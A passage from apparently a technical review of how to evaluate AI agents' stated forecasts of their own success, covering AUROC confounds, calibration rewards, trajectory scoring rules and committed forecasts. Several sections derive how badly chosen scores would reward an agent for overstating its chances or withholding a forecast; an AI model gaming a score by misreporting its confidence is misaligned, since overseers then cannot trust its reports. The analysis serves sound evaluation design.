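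- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. This removes difficulty but not position.
- Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares attempts at the same task only at the same step, which leaves foresight about the attempt.

Hathidara also restricts the measures to steps 0 to 2, and separately to step 0 alone. At step 0 the agent has chosen an action but hasn't seen its result. Every attempt at a task starts from the same description, so at this point attempts can differ only in the first action and the randomness in the agent's wording.

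The table compares the untrained agent's forecasts with a "forecast" that only falls as the step number rises.

| Comparison | Agent's forecast | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Within a task, all steps | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Within a task, same step | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Pooled, steps 0–2 | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| Pooled, step 0 | 0.562 | 0.500 |

Over all steps, the agent ranked its runs worse than a step counter did, even when Hathidara compared only runs of the same task. In the first three steps, the counter did no better than chance, so position can't explain the agent's AUROC of 0.689 there. Recognizing easy tasks probably explains most of it, since the agent's AUROC in those steps was 0.825 between tasks and 0.606 within them. The within-task figure comes from only 20 of the 128 test tasks, because on the others the attempts either all succeeded or all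 failed.

An evaluator needs repeated attempts at each task to separate foresight from position in the run. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that with one attempt per task, every pair of runs compared in a pooled AUROC comes from two different tasks. Differences in task difficulty alone could then produce any AUROC, however high.

Hathidara's data are limited to one recorded run per game in ALFWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld, and the simulated online shop WebShop. A formula that predicted outcomes from only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in the three environments. Agents trained on these runs to forecast the outcomes reached 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850, beating the formula only in WebShop.

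Training still added information to the forecasts beyond step number and output length. After Hathidara removed the part of each forecast that those two could explain, the trained agents' AUROCs were 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained agent's were between 0.479 and 0.534. It isn't possible to tell from these recordings whether the remaining information was about the tasks or the individual attempts.

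### Learning which tasks will fail

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld. It made six attempts at each training task, and the outcome of each attempt, $Y$, became the label for all its steps. In the simplest version, a forecast $c$ earned

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2 + 0.1 \times 4c(1-c) + 0.2e$$

The first part is the Brier score turned into a reward. The middle part is a bonus for keeping the forecast away from 0 and 1. The term $e$ is 1 if the agent wrote its forecast in the required format. The training strengthened steps whose reward was above the average for the six attempts, and steps from attempts whose success was above the average for the six.

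With the bonus, this reward is no longer proper. If the true chance of success is $q$, the forecast with the highest expected reward is $(q+0.2)/1.4$, which is 14% when failure is certain and 86% when success is certain. The distortion preserves the order of the forecasts, so it needn't harm discrimination. On the recorded WebShop runs, six different reward formulas, not all of them proper, gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone.

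Three other versions changed the formula. "Balanced" versions gave successes and failures equal total weight, and "dispersion" versions replaced the bonus with one that rewarded forecasts for differing from the task's average forecast. A control version rewarded only the format.

| Version | Pooled AUROC, steps 0–2 | Between tasks, steps 0–2 | Within a task, steps 0–2 | Pooled AUROC, step 0 | ECE, all steps |
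|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.689 | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.562 | 0.419 |
| Format only | 0.708 | 0.858 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.429 |
| Brier | 0.761 | 0.862 | 0.585 | 0.642 | 0.115 |
| Balanced Brier | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.657 | 0.697 | 0.114 |
| Brier, dispersion | 0.790 | 0.897 | 0.661 | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| Balanced, dispersion | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.587 | 0.670 | 0.053 |

All four calibration rewards improved the pooled AUROC in the early window, by 0.048 to 0.101, without lowering the success rate. The change at step 0 is the most informative. When Hathidara removed the randomness from the untrained agent's output in a check on 64 tasks, the agent said exactly 50% at step 0 every time. The trained agents could already rank tasks at step 0, but their within-task AUROC was still indistinguishable from chance.

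Training therefore seems to have brought forward a ranking of tasks that the untrained agent formed only after its first feedback. It didn't make that ranking more useful for choosing tasks. If a user had attempted only the half of tasks with the highest average early confidence, 36% of runs would have succeeded before training and 35% to 36% after.

The training method could explain why tasks came first. When all six attempts at a task fail, the agent can't tell from their outcomes which attempt was better, and the calibration reward favors lower forecasts at every step of that task, including step 0.

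The evidence that the agent did *not* learn to judge attempts is weaker. Hathidara chose early within-task AUROC as the main test in advance, and no version passed it. But each before-and-after comparison used only the 7 to 13 tasks that had mixed outcomes both times. For the Brier version with dispersion, the estimated change was −0.092, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.262 to +0.062, so a modest improvement is still possible.

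In TextWorld, Hathidara reports better foresight about attempts. On tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at step 0 and by 0.070 over steps 0 to 2. However, the average over all mixed tasks for steps 0 to 2 rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, both about chance, and the format-only control reached 0.517. Hathidara doesn't credit the gain to the calibration reward, and the gain is weak evidence that the agent could tell good attempts from bad ones.

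In larger datasets, too, a pooled AUROC reveals little about the attempt itself. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, trained programs to predict failure from the record of a coding agent's run. In their pooled AUROC, 99.66% of the comparisons were between runs on different tasks. The programs reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the task reached 0.92.

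*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated attempts at the same task. For 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, its predictors had a pooled AUROC of 0.66 to 0.67 during the first 20 turns, but a within-task AUROC of 0.49 to 0.50, about chance. For three older Llama models, within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. These predictors were programs separate from the agent, and an agent's own forecast could draw on more information. But probes of two models' internal activations did little better than chance within tasks during the first ten turns.

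Predicting which tasks an agent will fail is real foresight, and users need it before handing over a task. Deciding whether to stop a run requires information about that particular attempt. In simulations with one model's recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 after five turns for early stopping to solve more tasks with the same number of tokens.

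### How much of the calibration was the base rate

Hathidara's training cut ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12, but an agent could achieve most of that fall by learning one number, the share of steps that belong to successful runs. In the untrained agent's test, 20.1% of runs succeeded but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so failed runs were on average about four times as long as successful ones. The untrained agent's average forecast was 48%. After training, it was between 8% and 16%, much closer to the 5.7% share of steps.

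A constant forecast equal to the share of steps that came from successful runs would have an ECE of zero and, on the untrained agent's runs, a Brier score of about 0.054. Across all versions, that share ranged from 4.6% to 5.7%, so the matching constant forecasts would score 0.044 to 0.054. The trained agents also scored 0.044 to 0.054, so over all steps their probabilities were hardly more accurate than a constant forecast. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to learning the base rate.

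The early window gives better evidence of skill. Successful runs accounted for about 20% of steps in that window, and a constant forecast would score 0.15 to 0.16. The trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.229 before training.

Some of the remaining error probably came from the reward itself. When the true chance of success averages 5%, the forecasts that maximize reward under the simplest formula average 18%. The agent trained with that formula gave forecasts averaging 16%. This was 11 points above the share of successful steps, a gap close to the agent's ECE of 0.115.

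The base rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts runs (20.1%) or steps (5.7%). An agent that said 20% at every step would be calibrated at the start of runs but have an ECE of about 0.14 over all steps. A higher step limit could increase that error by making failed runs longer, even if the agent succeeded just as often. Evaluators can correct for this by giving each run the same total weight, and scoring rules can also weight individual steps.

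### Early and late errors that cancel

Pooling forecasts from different checkpoints can hide calibration errors as well as exaggerate them. Lin and colleagues call a forecaster calibrated over a run only if it is calibrated separately at every checkpoint, among the runs that reach that checkpoint. A common shortcut is to pool the forecasts from all checkpoints and compute a single ECE, which they call trajectory-checkpoint ECE, or TC-ECE. Each forecast counts once and is paired with the final outcome of its run.

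Suppose an agent puts its chance of success at 50% at both an early and a late checkpoint. All 100 runs reach the early checkpoint, and 60 of them succeed. Only 50 runs reach the late one, and 15 of those succeed. The agent's forecast is 10 points too low at the early checkpoint and 20 points too high at the late one. But across both checkpoints, 75 of the 150 forecasts, or 50%, come from runs that succeed, so TC-ECE is zero.

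Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent had at most six steps per question and gave its chance of a correct final answer at each one. TC-ECE was 0.125. The results by step show what went into that number:

| Step | Runs reaching it | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap (points) | Gap after correction (points) |
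|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −16.6 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +27.8 | +26.3 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28.3 | +31.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 |

The agent became overconfident in two ways. From step 1 to step 3, its forecasts rose by 35 points, while the success rate of the runs that got that far barely changed. After step 3, most of the successful runs had finished, and the agent lowered its forecasts for the runs that continued, but not nearly enough. It seems to have underestimated how strongly still searching predicted failure.

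Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction to the forecasts from all steps (last column). This lowered TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks close to perfect, but the gaps from step 4 onwards stayed about as large as before.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend calculating ECE at each step and reporting the average and the worst. For the uncorrected forecasts, the average was 0.196 and the worst was 0.289. Both figures exclude steps 5 and 6, where the gaps were largest, because each had fewer than 30 forecasts.

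The worst-step ECE can look high even when a forecaster is well calibrated, because ECE tends to be too high in small groups and taking the largest of several noisy values raises it further. Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, with the same number of forecasts per step as the real data. Its worst-step ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE, and the ratio was between 1.1 and 5.0 in 95% of simulations. The agent's ratio was 2.3, so its worst-step ECE is not evidence of a problem at particular steps. After the pooled correction, the ratio was 9.3, well above the simulated range.

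The signed gap, which shows whether forecasts are too high or too low, gave clearer evidence and works with smaller groups. It averaged −9.6 points early in the runs and +28.6 points late, a difference of 38.1 points (95% confidence interval 24.8 to 50.5).

### When a step counter beats the agent

Lin and colleagues also compared each agent with a formula, fitted on separate runs, that predicts the probability of success from the step number alone. On HotpotQA, the formula had a TC-ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.125 for the agent's own forecasts, and an AUROC of 0.562, compared with 0.591. The agent seemed to rank runs slightly better but give worse probabilities, though neither difference remained significant after correction for twelve comparisons.

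Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%) but was less well calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early and 0.608 late, although the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Its runs were so short and uniform that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and here the agent's forecasts ranked runs significantly better than the step number did.

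The ALFWorld test was longer, with up to 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51.4% of 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 31.7% of 416. The table also includes the running product of the agent's confidence in each step.

| Forecast | Qwen: TC-ECE | Qwen: AUROC | Llama: TC-ECE | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Agent's own, corrected | 0.008 | 0.549 | below 0.001 | 0.498 |
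| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step number alone | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

Step number predicted success with better calibration and ranking than either agent's own forecasts. Both agents became more overconfident as they worked. Qwen's forecasts were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's were 30 points too high at first and 83 points too high at the end.

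The corrected Llama forecasts have almost no calibration error, but they don't help rank runs by their chance of success. Their Brier score of 0.098 matches that of a constant forecast of 11%, the share of steps that belonged to successful runs.

Llama's uncorrected AUROC of 0.293 is far below chance, and Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor would do better to ignore its forecasts. That is true if the monitor compares forecasts from different steps, but position in the run could also produce such a low score. Llama's average forecast must have risen from roughly 60% early in the runs to more than 83% late, when most of the runs still going were failures. In the example of 10-step successes and 30-step failures, a forecast that rose with each step would have an AUROC of 0.17, despite ranking runs no worse than chance at any one step. Hathidara's depth-matched measure could show whether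 Llama's forecasts were misleading at a given step or only across steps.

The product of step confidences may have benefited from position in the opposite direction. Each additional confidence below 1 lowers the product, so the product works partly as a step counter. Its AUROC for Qwen was 0.732, statistically indistinguishable from the step counter's 0.755.

The step number was informative in ALFWorld because lost time was so hard to make up. The environment includes a planner that can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first action that moved each agent further from it. This error came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. In about 60% of the runs with such an error, the agent later got back to where it had been. But only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's runs with an error succeeded, which Lin and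 colleagues attribute to the steps spent recovering.

### Checkpoints at a share of the run

Many studies report forecasts at 25% or 50% of a run. An evaluator can place these checkpoints only after the run has ended, because its length isn't known until then. The 25% checkpoint falls at step 2 of an 8-step run and at step 10 of a 40-step run. If long runs usually fail, a checkpoint that falls at a later step already suggests failure.

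Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with Automata, a program that predicts failure from the pattern of an agent's activities. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn chosen to give it a similar number of turns. The run's final length alone gave 0.614, so most of the apparent skill above 0.566 probably came from the choice of checkpoint.

Lin and colleagues found the same when they added each run's final length to their step-number formula. On HotpotQA, the formula's AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. In Qwen's ALFWorld runs, its Brier score fell from 0.168 to about 0.003, which removed nearly all the error. Successful runs there usually stop early and failed ones tend to use up the budget, so the final length is almost enough to tell whether a run succeeded.

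Measuring by share of the run can reverse a finding. On HotpotQA, the agent was underconfident at step 1 but overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. Most runs had three steps, so their first step came a third of the way through, after the first quarter had ended. The first quarter therefore included only runs of four or more steps, which mostly failed.

This affects two sets of results discussed earlier. Kaddour's forecasters read a set share of each run, so a longer excerpt tended to come from a longer run. Li and colleagues also placed their checkpoints by share of the run. The final length wasn't available to their agents when they stated their confidence, but the evaluators used it to choose which statements to compare. If confidence tends to fall with each step, the halfway point of a long, failed run will have a low forecast, which raises AUROC without any foresight, and if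 confidence tends to rise, the same choice lowers AUROC. The weak results halfway through could therefore be too high or too low.

Checkpoints at fixed step numbers, or at fixed shares of a budget set in advance (such as step 25 of a permitted 50), avoid the leak. But runs that end before a checkpoint drop out, so scores at steps 5 and 20 come from different sets of runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for this by following only the 63,657 Llama runs that reached at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the improvement didn't come from shorter runs dropping out. The result applies only to runs that reach ten turns, and someone watching live can't tell at turn one which runs will.

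## Scoring every forecast in a run with one rule

Step-by-step scores show where an agent's forecasts go wrong, but a single number for the whole run makes it easier to compare two forecasting methods. Raghu and colleagues propose one, the Trajectory Proper Score. It compares every forecast in a run with the final outcome using a proper scoring rule, multiplies each result by a weight that the evaluator fixed in advance, and adds up the products. With the Brier score as the rule, a run of $T$ steps with forecasts $c_1, \dots, c_T$ scores

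$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(c_t-Y)^2$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. A lower score is better, as with the Brier score, though Raghu and colleagues reverse the sign.

### Why the truth scores best at every step

Given the history at step $t$, a forecast of $c_t$ has an expected Brier score of $q_t(1-q_t)+(c_t-q_t)^2$. The expected score for the whole run is therefore

$$\sum_t w_t\,E[q_t(1-q_t)] + \sum_t w_t\,E[(c_t-q_t)^2]$$

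The agent's forecasts don't affect the first sum. The second sum is zero if the agent states the true chance at every step, and positive otherwise. Since every weight is positive, an error at one step can't cancel an error at another. The argument holds even though the forecasts in a run all concern the same outcome and may depend on each other.

The proof assumes that the agent's way of working stays fixed. Raghu and colleagues therefore recommend the score for training a separate forecaster, but not as a reward for the agent that does the task.

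Some evaluations reduce a run's forecasts to one number, such as their average, before scoring, which can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at step 1 and moves to 70% or 30% at step 2, with equal probability. A truthful agent's average is 60% or 40%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.22. An agent that says 50% and then exaggerates to 90% or 10% gets a better expected score of 0.21, because its average of 70% or 30% matches the true chance at step 2. Scoring only the lowest forecast also rewards exaggeration, because an agent can say 100% at step 1 without being penalized. Scoring only the last forecast doesn't penalize truthful forecasts, but it ignores the earlier ones.

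### Choosing the weights

Raghu and colleagues mostly use weights that fall steadily from the first step to the last:

$$w_t=\frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}$$

With five forecasts, the weights are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. They also test equal weights, weights that halve at each step, and weights that rise steadily. The table shows all four weightings applied to the five moments of the four-stage task, for the truthful agent and for the agent that says 0.9 at the start and is truthful afterwards.

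| Weights | Share of the first forecast | Truthful agent | Agent that says 0.9 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 7% | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Equal | 20% | 0.134 | 0.182 |
| Falling steadily | 33% | 0.174 | 0.254 |
| Halving | 52% | 0.201 | 0.325 |

The truthful agent scores better in every row, as the proof implies, but its lead grows from 0.016 to 0.124 as the weight moves towards the start. The truthful agent's score also gets worse, because early outcomes are harder to predict. An evaluator who picked the weights after seeing the forecasts could therefore make the overstatement look trivial or serious.

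The weights should depend on the decision that the forecasts will inform. Raghu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to early forecasts for warnings and handovers, more to late forecasts when the final confidence matters most, and equal weight to all forecasts when every step matters equally. Weights that fall linearly give early forecasts only limited protection from being outweighed in long runs. In a run of $T$ steps, the first forecast gets $2/(T+1)$ of the total weight, which is about 4% when $T = 50$. If the weights instead halve at each step, the first forecast always gets at least half of the total.

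### What the score found in one model's forecasts

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. At every step, the model stated the probability that it would complete the task correctly. The tasks came from four benchmarks: StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require searching Wikipedia), HotpotQA, Tau2-Bench (customer support) and WebShop.

On Tau2-Bench, the model completed 44% of 201 runs, but most of its forecasts were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Platt scaling, fitted on one half of the runs and applied to the other, lowered these to 33%, 34% and 47%. The Trajectory Proper Score changed greatly, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.623 to 0.611.

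The main experiments used the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. The stated forecasts scored 6.35, the corrected ones 0.679, and a constant forecast of the base rate 0.687. The 6.35 depends heavily on how forecasts of 100% are handled. Such a forecast scores infinity if the run fails, so Raghu and colleagues capped forecasts just below 100%, at a level where a failure scores 13.8. With a cap of 99.9%, the same failure would score 6.9.

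The Brier version avoids this problem and leads to the same conclusion. The table uses it with steadily falling weights, for runs with a known outcome.

| Benchmark | Success rate | Stated forecasts | Corrected forecasts | Constant base rate | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 84% | 0.178 | 0.128 | 0.133 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 0.356 | 0.242 | 0.243 | 0.56 |
| Tau2-Bench | 44% | 0.543 | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.62 |

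On all three benchmarks, the stated forecasts scored worse than the constant one. After correction, they scored about the same or slightly better, so most of the shortfall came from miscalibration, and the forecasts contained little information about whether the agent would succeed.

The table also shows that scores aren't comparable between agents that succeed at different rates. StrategyQA's stated forecasts score better (0.178) than Tau2-Bench's corrected ones (0.243) only because 84% of the StrategyQA runs succeeded, which made their outcomes easier to predict. Relative to the base rate on the same runs, the StrategyQA forecasts are worse. The proof guarantees only that truthful forecasting is an agent's best policy on its own runs, so a report should give each agent's margin over its own base rate.

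### Runs cut off by a step budget

Some runs reach the step limit before anyone can tell whether they would have succeeded. Leaving them out changes the set of runs, usually by removing hard tasks. Raghu and colleagues instead score a run cut off at step $Z$ as a mixture of success and failure, using the true chance at that step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{Z} w_t\left[q_Z(1-c_t)^2+(1-q_Z)c_t^2\right]$$

This keeps the truth optimal for the forecasts made before the cut-off, under two assumptions:

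- For a given task, the moment of the cut-off doesn't depend on when the outcome would have been settled. A fixed limit of 30 steps satisfies this, but a monitor that stops hopeless-looking runs doesn't.
- Once we know the history up to the cut-off, the fact that the run was cut off tells us nothing more about whether it would have succeeded.

The evaluator also needs $q_Z$. Raghu and colleagues estimated it for 100 HotpotQA runs that had hit the seven-step limit by continuing each one up to ten times. In the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, 24% of continuations succeeded on average (95% confidence interval 15% to 33%). About two thirds of these runs had no successful continuations, but 23% had continuations that succeeded more than half the time.

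Without such estimates, an evaluator may count every cut-off run as a failure. The best forecast is then the chance that the run will succeed *within the limit*. If a run has a 60% chance of succeeding eventually and a 45% chance of doing so before the limit, the best forecast is 45%.

HotpotQA shows how far the two targets can differ. Of 2,000 runs, 1,529 finished with a known outcome and 458 hit the seven-step limit. The finished runs succeeded 58% of the time. Only 45% of runs succeeded within seven steps, but about 50% would eventually have succeeded if the resumed runs are typical of all those cut off. A constant forecast of 50% would therefore be about right for eventual success, too high for success within seven steps, and too low for the finished runs.

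Success within the limit is a sensible target if the agent knows the limit and the question mentions it, as Barkan's did. Raghu and colleagues asked about eventual success, so counting cut-off runs as failures scored the forecasts on a different question. On the resumed HotpotQA runs, this made the corrected forecasts look better than they were (a logarithmic score of 0.469 instead of 0.574 using the estimated chances) and the uncorrected forecasts look worse (1.925 instead of 1.287).

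WebShop had the largest share of cut-off runs. Of its 500 runs, 163 finished, 145 hit the limit of 30 steps, and 192 ended because the agent wrote something the software couldn't read. The runs that hit the limit lasted three times as long as those that finished, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Including the cut-off runs as failures improved the corrected forecasts' score from 0.816 to 0.657.

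The corrected forecasts averaged 38%, and low forecasts score well on runs labelled as failures, so that improvement isn't evidence of skill. The score for a constant forecast of the base rate improved slightly more, which reduced the agent's lead over it from 0.012 to 0.009. With halving weights, the agent fell behind the constant forecast. A measure based on the probabilities of the model's own words averaged 70%, and its score got worse by 2.07.

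Raghu and colleagues exclude the 192 unreadable runs, 38% of all attempts, because an agent that writes malformed output is probably struggling, which violates the second assumption. For a user, though, these runs failed. Counting them as failures keeps them in the record and requires no assumption about what might have happened next.

### When run length depends on the outcome

The proof requires each forecast to have the same weight whether the run succeeds or fails. Raghu and colleagues set the weights based on each run's actual length, which can break the guarantee. The following derivation shows how.

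Suppose successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 40. With steadily falling weights, the first forecast has a weight of 2/11 in a successful run and 2/41 in a failed one. The agent doesn't know which kind of run it is in. If its true chance of success is $q$, a first forecast of $c$ adds an expected

$$q\cdot\tfrac{2}{11}(1-c)^2+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{2}{41}c^2$$

to its score. This is lowest when

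$$c=\frac{q\cdot\frac{2}{11}}{q\cdot\frac{2}{11}+(1-q)\cdot\frac{2}{41}}$$

If the true chance of success is 50%, the forecast with the best expected score is 41/52, or about 79%. Saying 79% instead of 50% lowers the first forecast's expected contribution from 0.029 to 0.019. The agent gains by overstating its chances because the same error counts almost four times as much in a short, successful run as in a long, failed one.

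The distortion changes during the run. If the true chance of success stays at 50% for the first ten forecasts, the forecast that scores best falls from 79% at step 1 to 71% at step 5 and 32% at step 10. An agent trained to minimize this score would seem to lose confidence as it worked, even though its chance of success had not changed.

This is an example of a general result in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). A proper score stops being proper when its weight depends on the outcome, because the forecast that scores best on average is then the true probability reweighted in the same way. In one of the paper's simulations, a forecaster's predictions are always far too high. Its average error over all cases is about four times that of the best possible forecaster (2.51 compared with 0.64), but its error is smaller when only the highest 5% of outcomes count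 (1.16 compared with 1.35).

Raghu and colleagues state their theorem for runs of a fixed length, and say that weights based on actual length should be read as applying it separately to runs of each length. Even read that way, the guarantee doesn't hold here. All the 10-step runs succeed, so the truthful forecast for that group would be 100%, but an agent at step 1 can't know that its run will take 10 steps.

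The same problem occurs without front-loading, when each run's weights are equal and add up to 1. If a success has 10 forecasts and a failure has 40, each forecast has a weight of 1/10 in a success and 1/40 in a failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success then gets the best expected score with a first forecast of 80%. Giving each run the same total weight stops long failures from dominating a pooled score, but it rewards overstatement when failures take longer than successes.

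The evaluator can fix this by basing the weights only on the step number and a budget set in advance. With a budget of 40 steps, the first forecast has a weight of 2/41 in every run, and the best forecast is again 50%. When a run ends early, the evaluator leaves the remaining weight unused and doesn't rescale the rest, so a 10-step run has 43% of the total weight of a 40-step run. The agent still has no incentive to misstate its chances, because the forecast at any step it reaches has the same weight whether the run succeeds or fails.

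It is unclear how much this affected the published results. The model wasn't rewarded according to the score, so the score can't have led it to exaggerate. But Raghu and colleagues fitted their Platt corrections with the same length-based weights, so the corrected forecasts may be somewhat distorted too. The WebShop results are the most likely to be affected, because the runs that were cut off and counted as failures were three times as long as the finished ones.

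### Checks that need no outcomes

An evaluator can find some faults before knowing whether any run succeeded. A truthful forecast has no predictable drift, so the expected next forecast, given everything known at the current step, equals the current one. If an evaluator can predict from an agent's history that its forecast will rise, the agent should have raised it already. Barkan's and Kaddour's studies found changes in coding agents' average confidence that fail this test.

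*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the test to language models' reasoning about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. Another model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each point. In 51 of 54 set-ups where a model reasoned step by step, beliefs that started high tended to rise further and those that started low tended to fall. On questions about future events, set-ups with stronger drift also had worse Brier scores.

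Random errors in the ratings would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so they are unlikely to explain the result. But the measure doesn't detect a drift that affects every forecast equally. An agent that raises all its forecasts by five points gets a perfect score of zero, so the evaluator should also check the average change. The experiments also studied how models reason without gathering new evidence, whereas agents get new evidence at almost every step.

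Drift may also fade as a model accumulates context. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that the probabilities Llama-3.1-8B gave to answers on a test of common sense drifted at first as it generated one answer after another, but became roughly stable once enough had accumulated.

Another check, like the earlier test of Metaculus, uses the fact that a truthful forecast's squared movement equals, on average, the drop in its uncertainty, where a forecast $c$ has uncertainty $c(1-c)$. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this equality into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

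In the first stage of the four-stage task, the truthful forecast starts at 0.410. It rises to 0.512 with probability 0.8 and falls to 0 with probability 0.2. The expected squared movement is

$$0.8\times0.102^2+0.2\times0.410^2=0.042$$

The uncertainty falls from 0.242 to an average of 0.200, also a difference of 0.042. The table shows the same comparison for three other agents, again without using the final outcomes.

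| Agent | Average change in forecast | Squared movement | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Says 0.9 at the start, then truthful | −0.49 | 0.282 | −0.110 |
| Can't see its failures | +0.10 | 0.010 | −0.008 |
| Always says 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that starts with a forecast of 0.9 clearly fails both checks. Its forecasts move a lot, yet they become less certain on average. The agent that can't detect its failures fails the drift check because its forecast rises in every run. Its forecast also moves too little over the whole task: uncertainty falls by 0.242, but movement is only 0.092.

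To apply the movement test, an evaluator subtracts the reduction in uncertainty from the squared movement at each step, averages the differences, and checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when the squared movements add up to at least 3 across runs. A truthful agent's squared movements add up to 0.242 per run in the four-stage task, so about 13 runs would be enough.

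They applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Noise in the stated numbers can also add movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce a 20% excess. In one of their simulations, noise added only about 2% when 95% of answers near 50% fell within a range 10 points wide. Rounding to the nearest 10% added about 9%, which matters for agents that use only a few round numbers.

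A single run rarely shows that an agent is updating badly. In a successful run of the four-stage task, even a truthful agent's forecast rises at every stage, from 0.41 to 1. Its forecasts show no drift on average only because they drop to zero in failed runs. An evaluator who excludes each run once it fails will see upward drift in truthful forecasts. To avoid this, the evaluator needs to collect a forecast after the step that ends a run, or enter the known result as 0 or 1.

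The movement test also misses drift that starts at 50%. If an agent always starts at 50% and then jumps to 90%, its forecasts clearly drift upward, but the movement and the uncertainty removed are both 0.16. Neither test can detect a problem with an agent that forecasts 90% at every step of every run, because its forecasts are consistent with each other. Finding errors in those forecasts requires comparing them with the outcomes.

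## Fixing forecasts before the outcome is nearly settled

Comparing a forecast with the outcome tests foresight only if the agent made the forecast while the outcome was still uncertain. A committed forecast is meant to guarantee this. The evaluator records it at a time chosen in advance and scores that forecast, whatever the agent says later.

### A committed forecast, step by step

For a coding agent, the procedure could run as follows:

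1. Before any run starts, the evaluator writes down the exact question, the moment of asking, the scoring rule and the reference forecast. The question names the limits, for example "Will the hidden tests pass within 50 steps?" The agent has no say in the moment.
2. At that moment, the evaluator saves the history and puts the question to a copy of the agent with its tools switched off. The copy knows everything the agent has seen but can't run one more test before answering. The working agent never sees the question, so the question can't change how it continues.
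3. The evaluator stores the number with the time, out of reach of the agent and out of sight of the grader.
4. Later forecasts go into the record as new entries and never overwrite the first.
5. If the answer is missing or unreadable, the evaluator enters a fallback number chosen in advance.
6. The headline score uses the first entry from every run that started. Revisions get a separate score.

On tasks as small as a single function, the forecast may still come after an attempt in the model's hidden reasoning.

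The fallback number matters because it affects whether an agent can improve its score by not answering. Suppose it is the base rate of 40%. An agent that knows its true chance $q$ can't gain by staying silent, because stating $q$ improves its expected Brier score by $(0.4-q)^2$. But an agent that would say 90% when its chance is 40% has an expected score of 0.49 if it answers and 0.24 if it doesn't. Giving every missing answer the worst possible score, 1, removes the incentive to stay silent, but it also treats a formatting fault as bad judgment.

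In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations help a model forecast the results of experiments. They fixed 3,708 forecast slots before looking at the outcomes and kept every slot in the analysis. They used a fallback for invalid answers and published how often they needed it, through an "integrity rate" that fell with each invalid answer.

One reason to keep even honest revisions out of the headline score is that forecasters judged on their record may be reluctant to revise. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models experts who file a locked first report, receive new evidence and then file a second report. Their pay depends on how able their record makes them look. A less able expert may stand by the first report against the new evidence, and learning that a colleague agreed with that report can strengthen the tendency. The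 model is about people with careers, so it applies to an AI agent only if something rewards the agent for its record. In that case, the evaluator should score revisions for accuracy alone and not show the agent other forecasts between its first and second reports.

### Four ways to tell that an outcome is nearly settled

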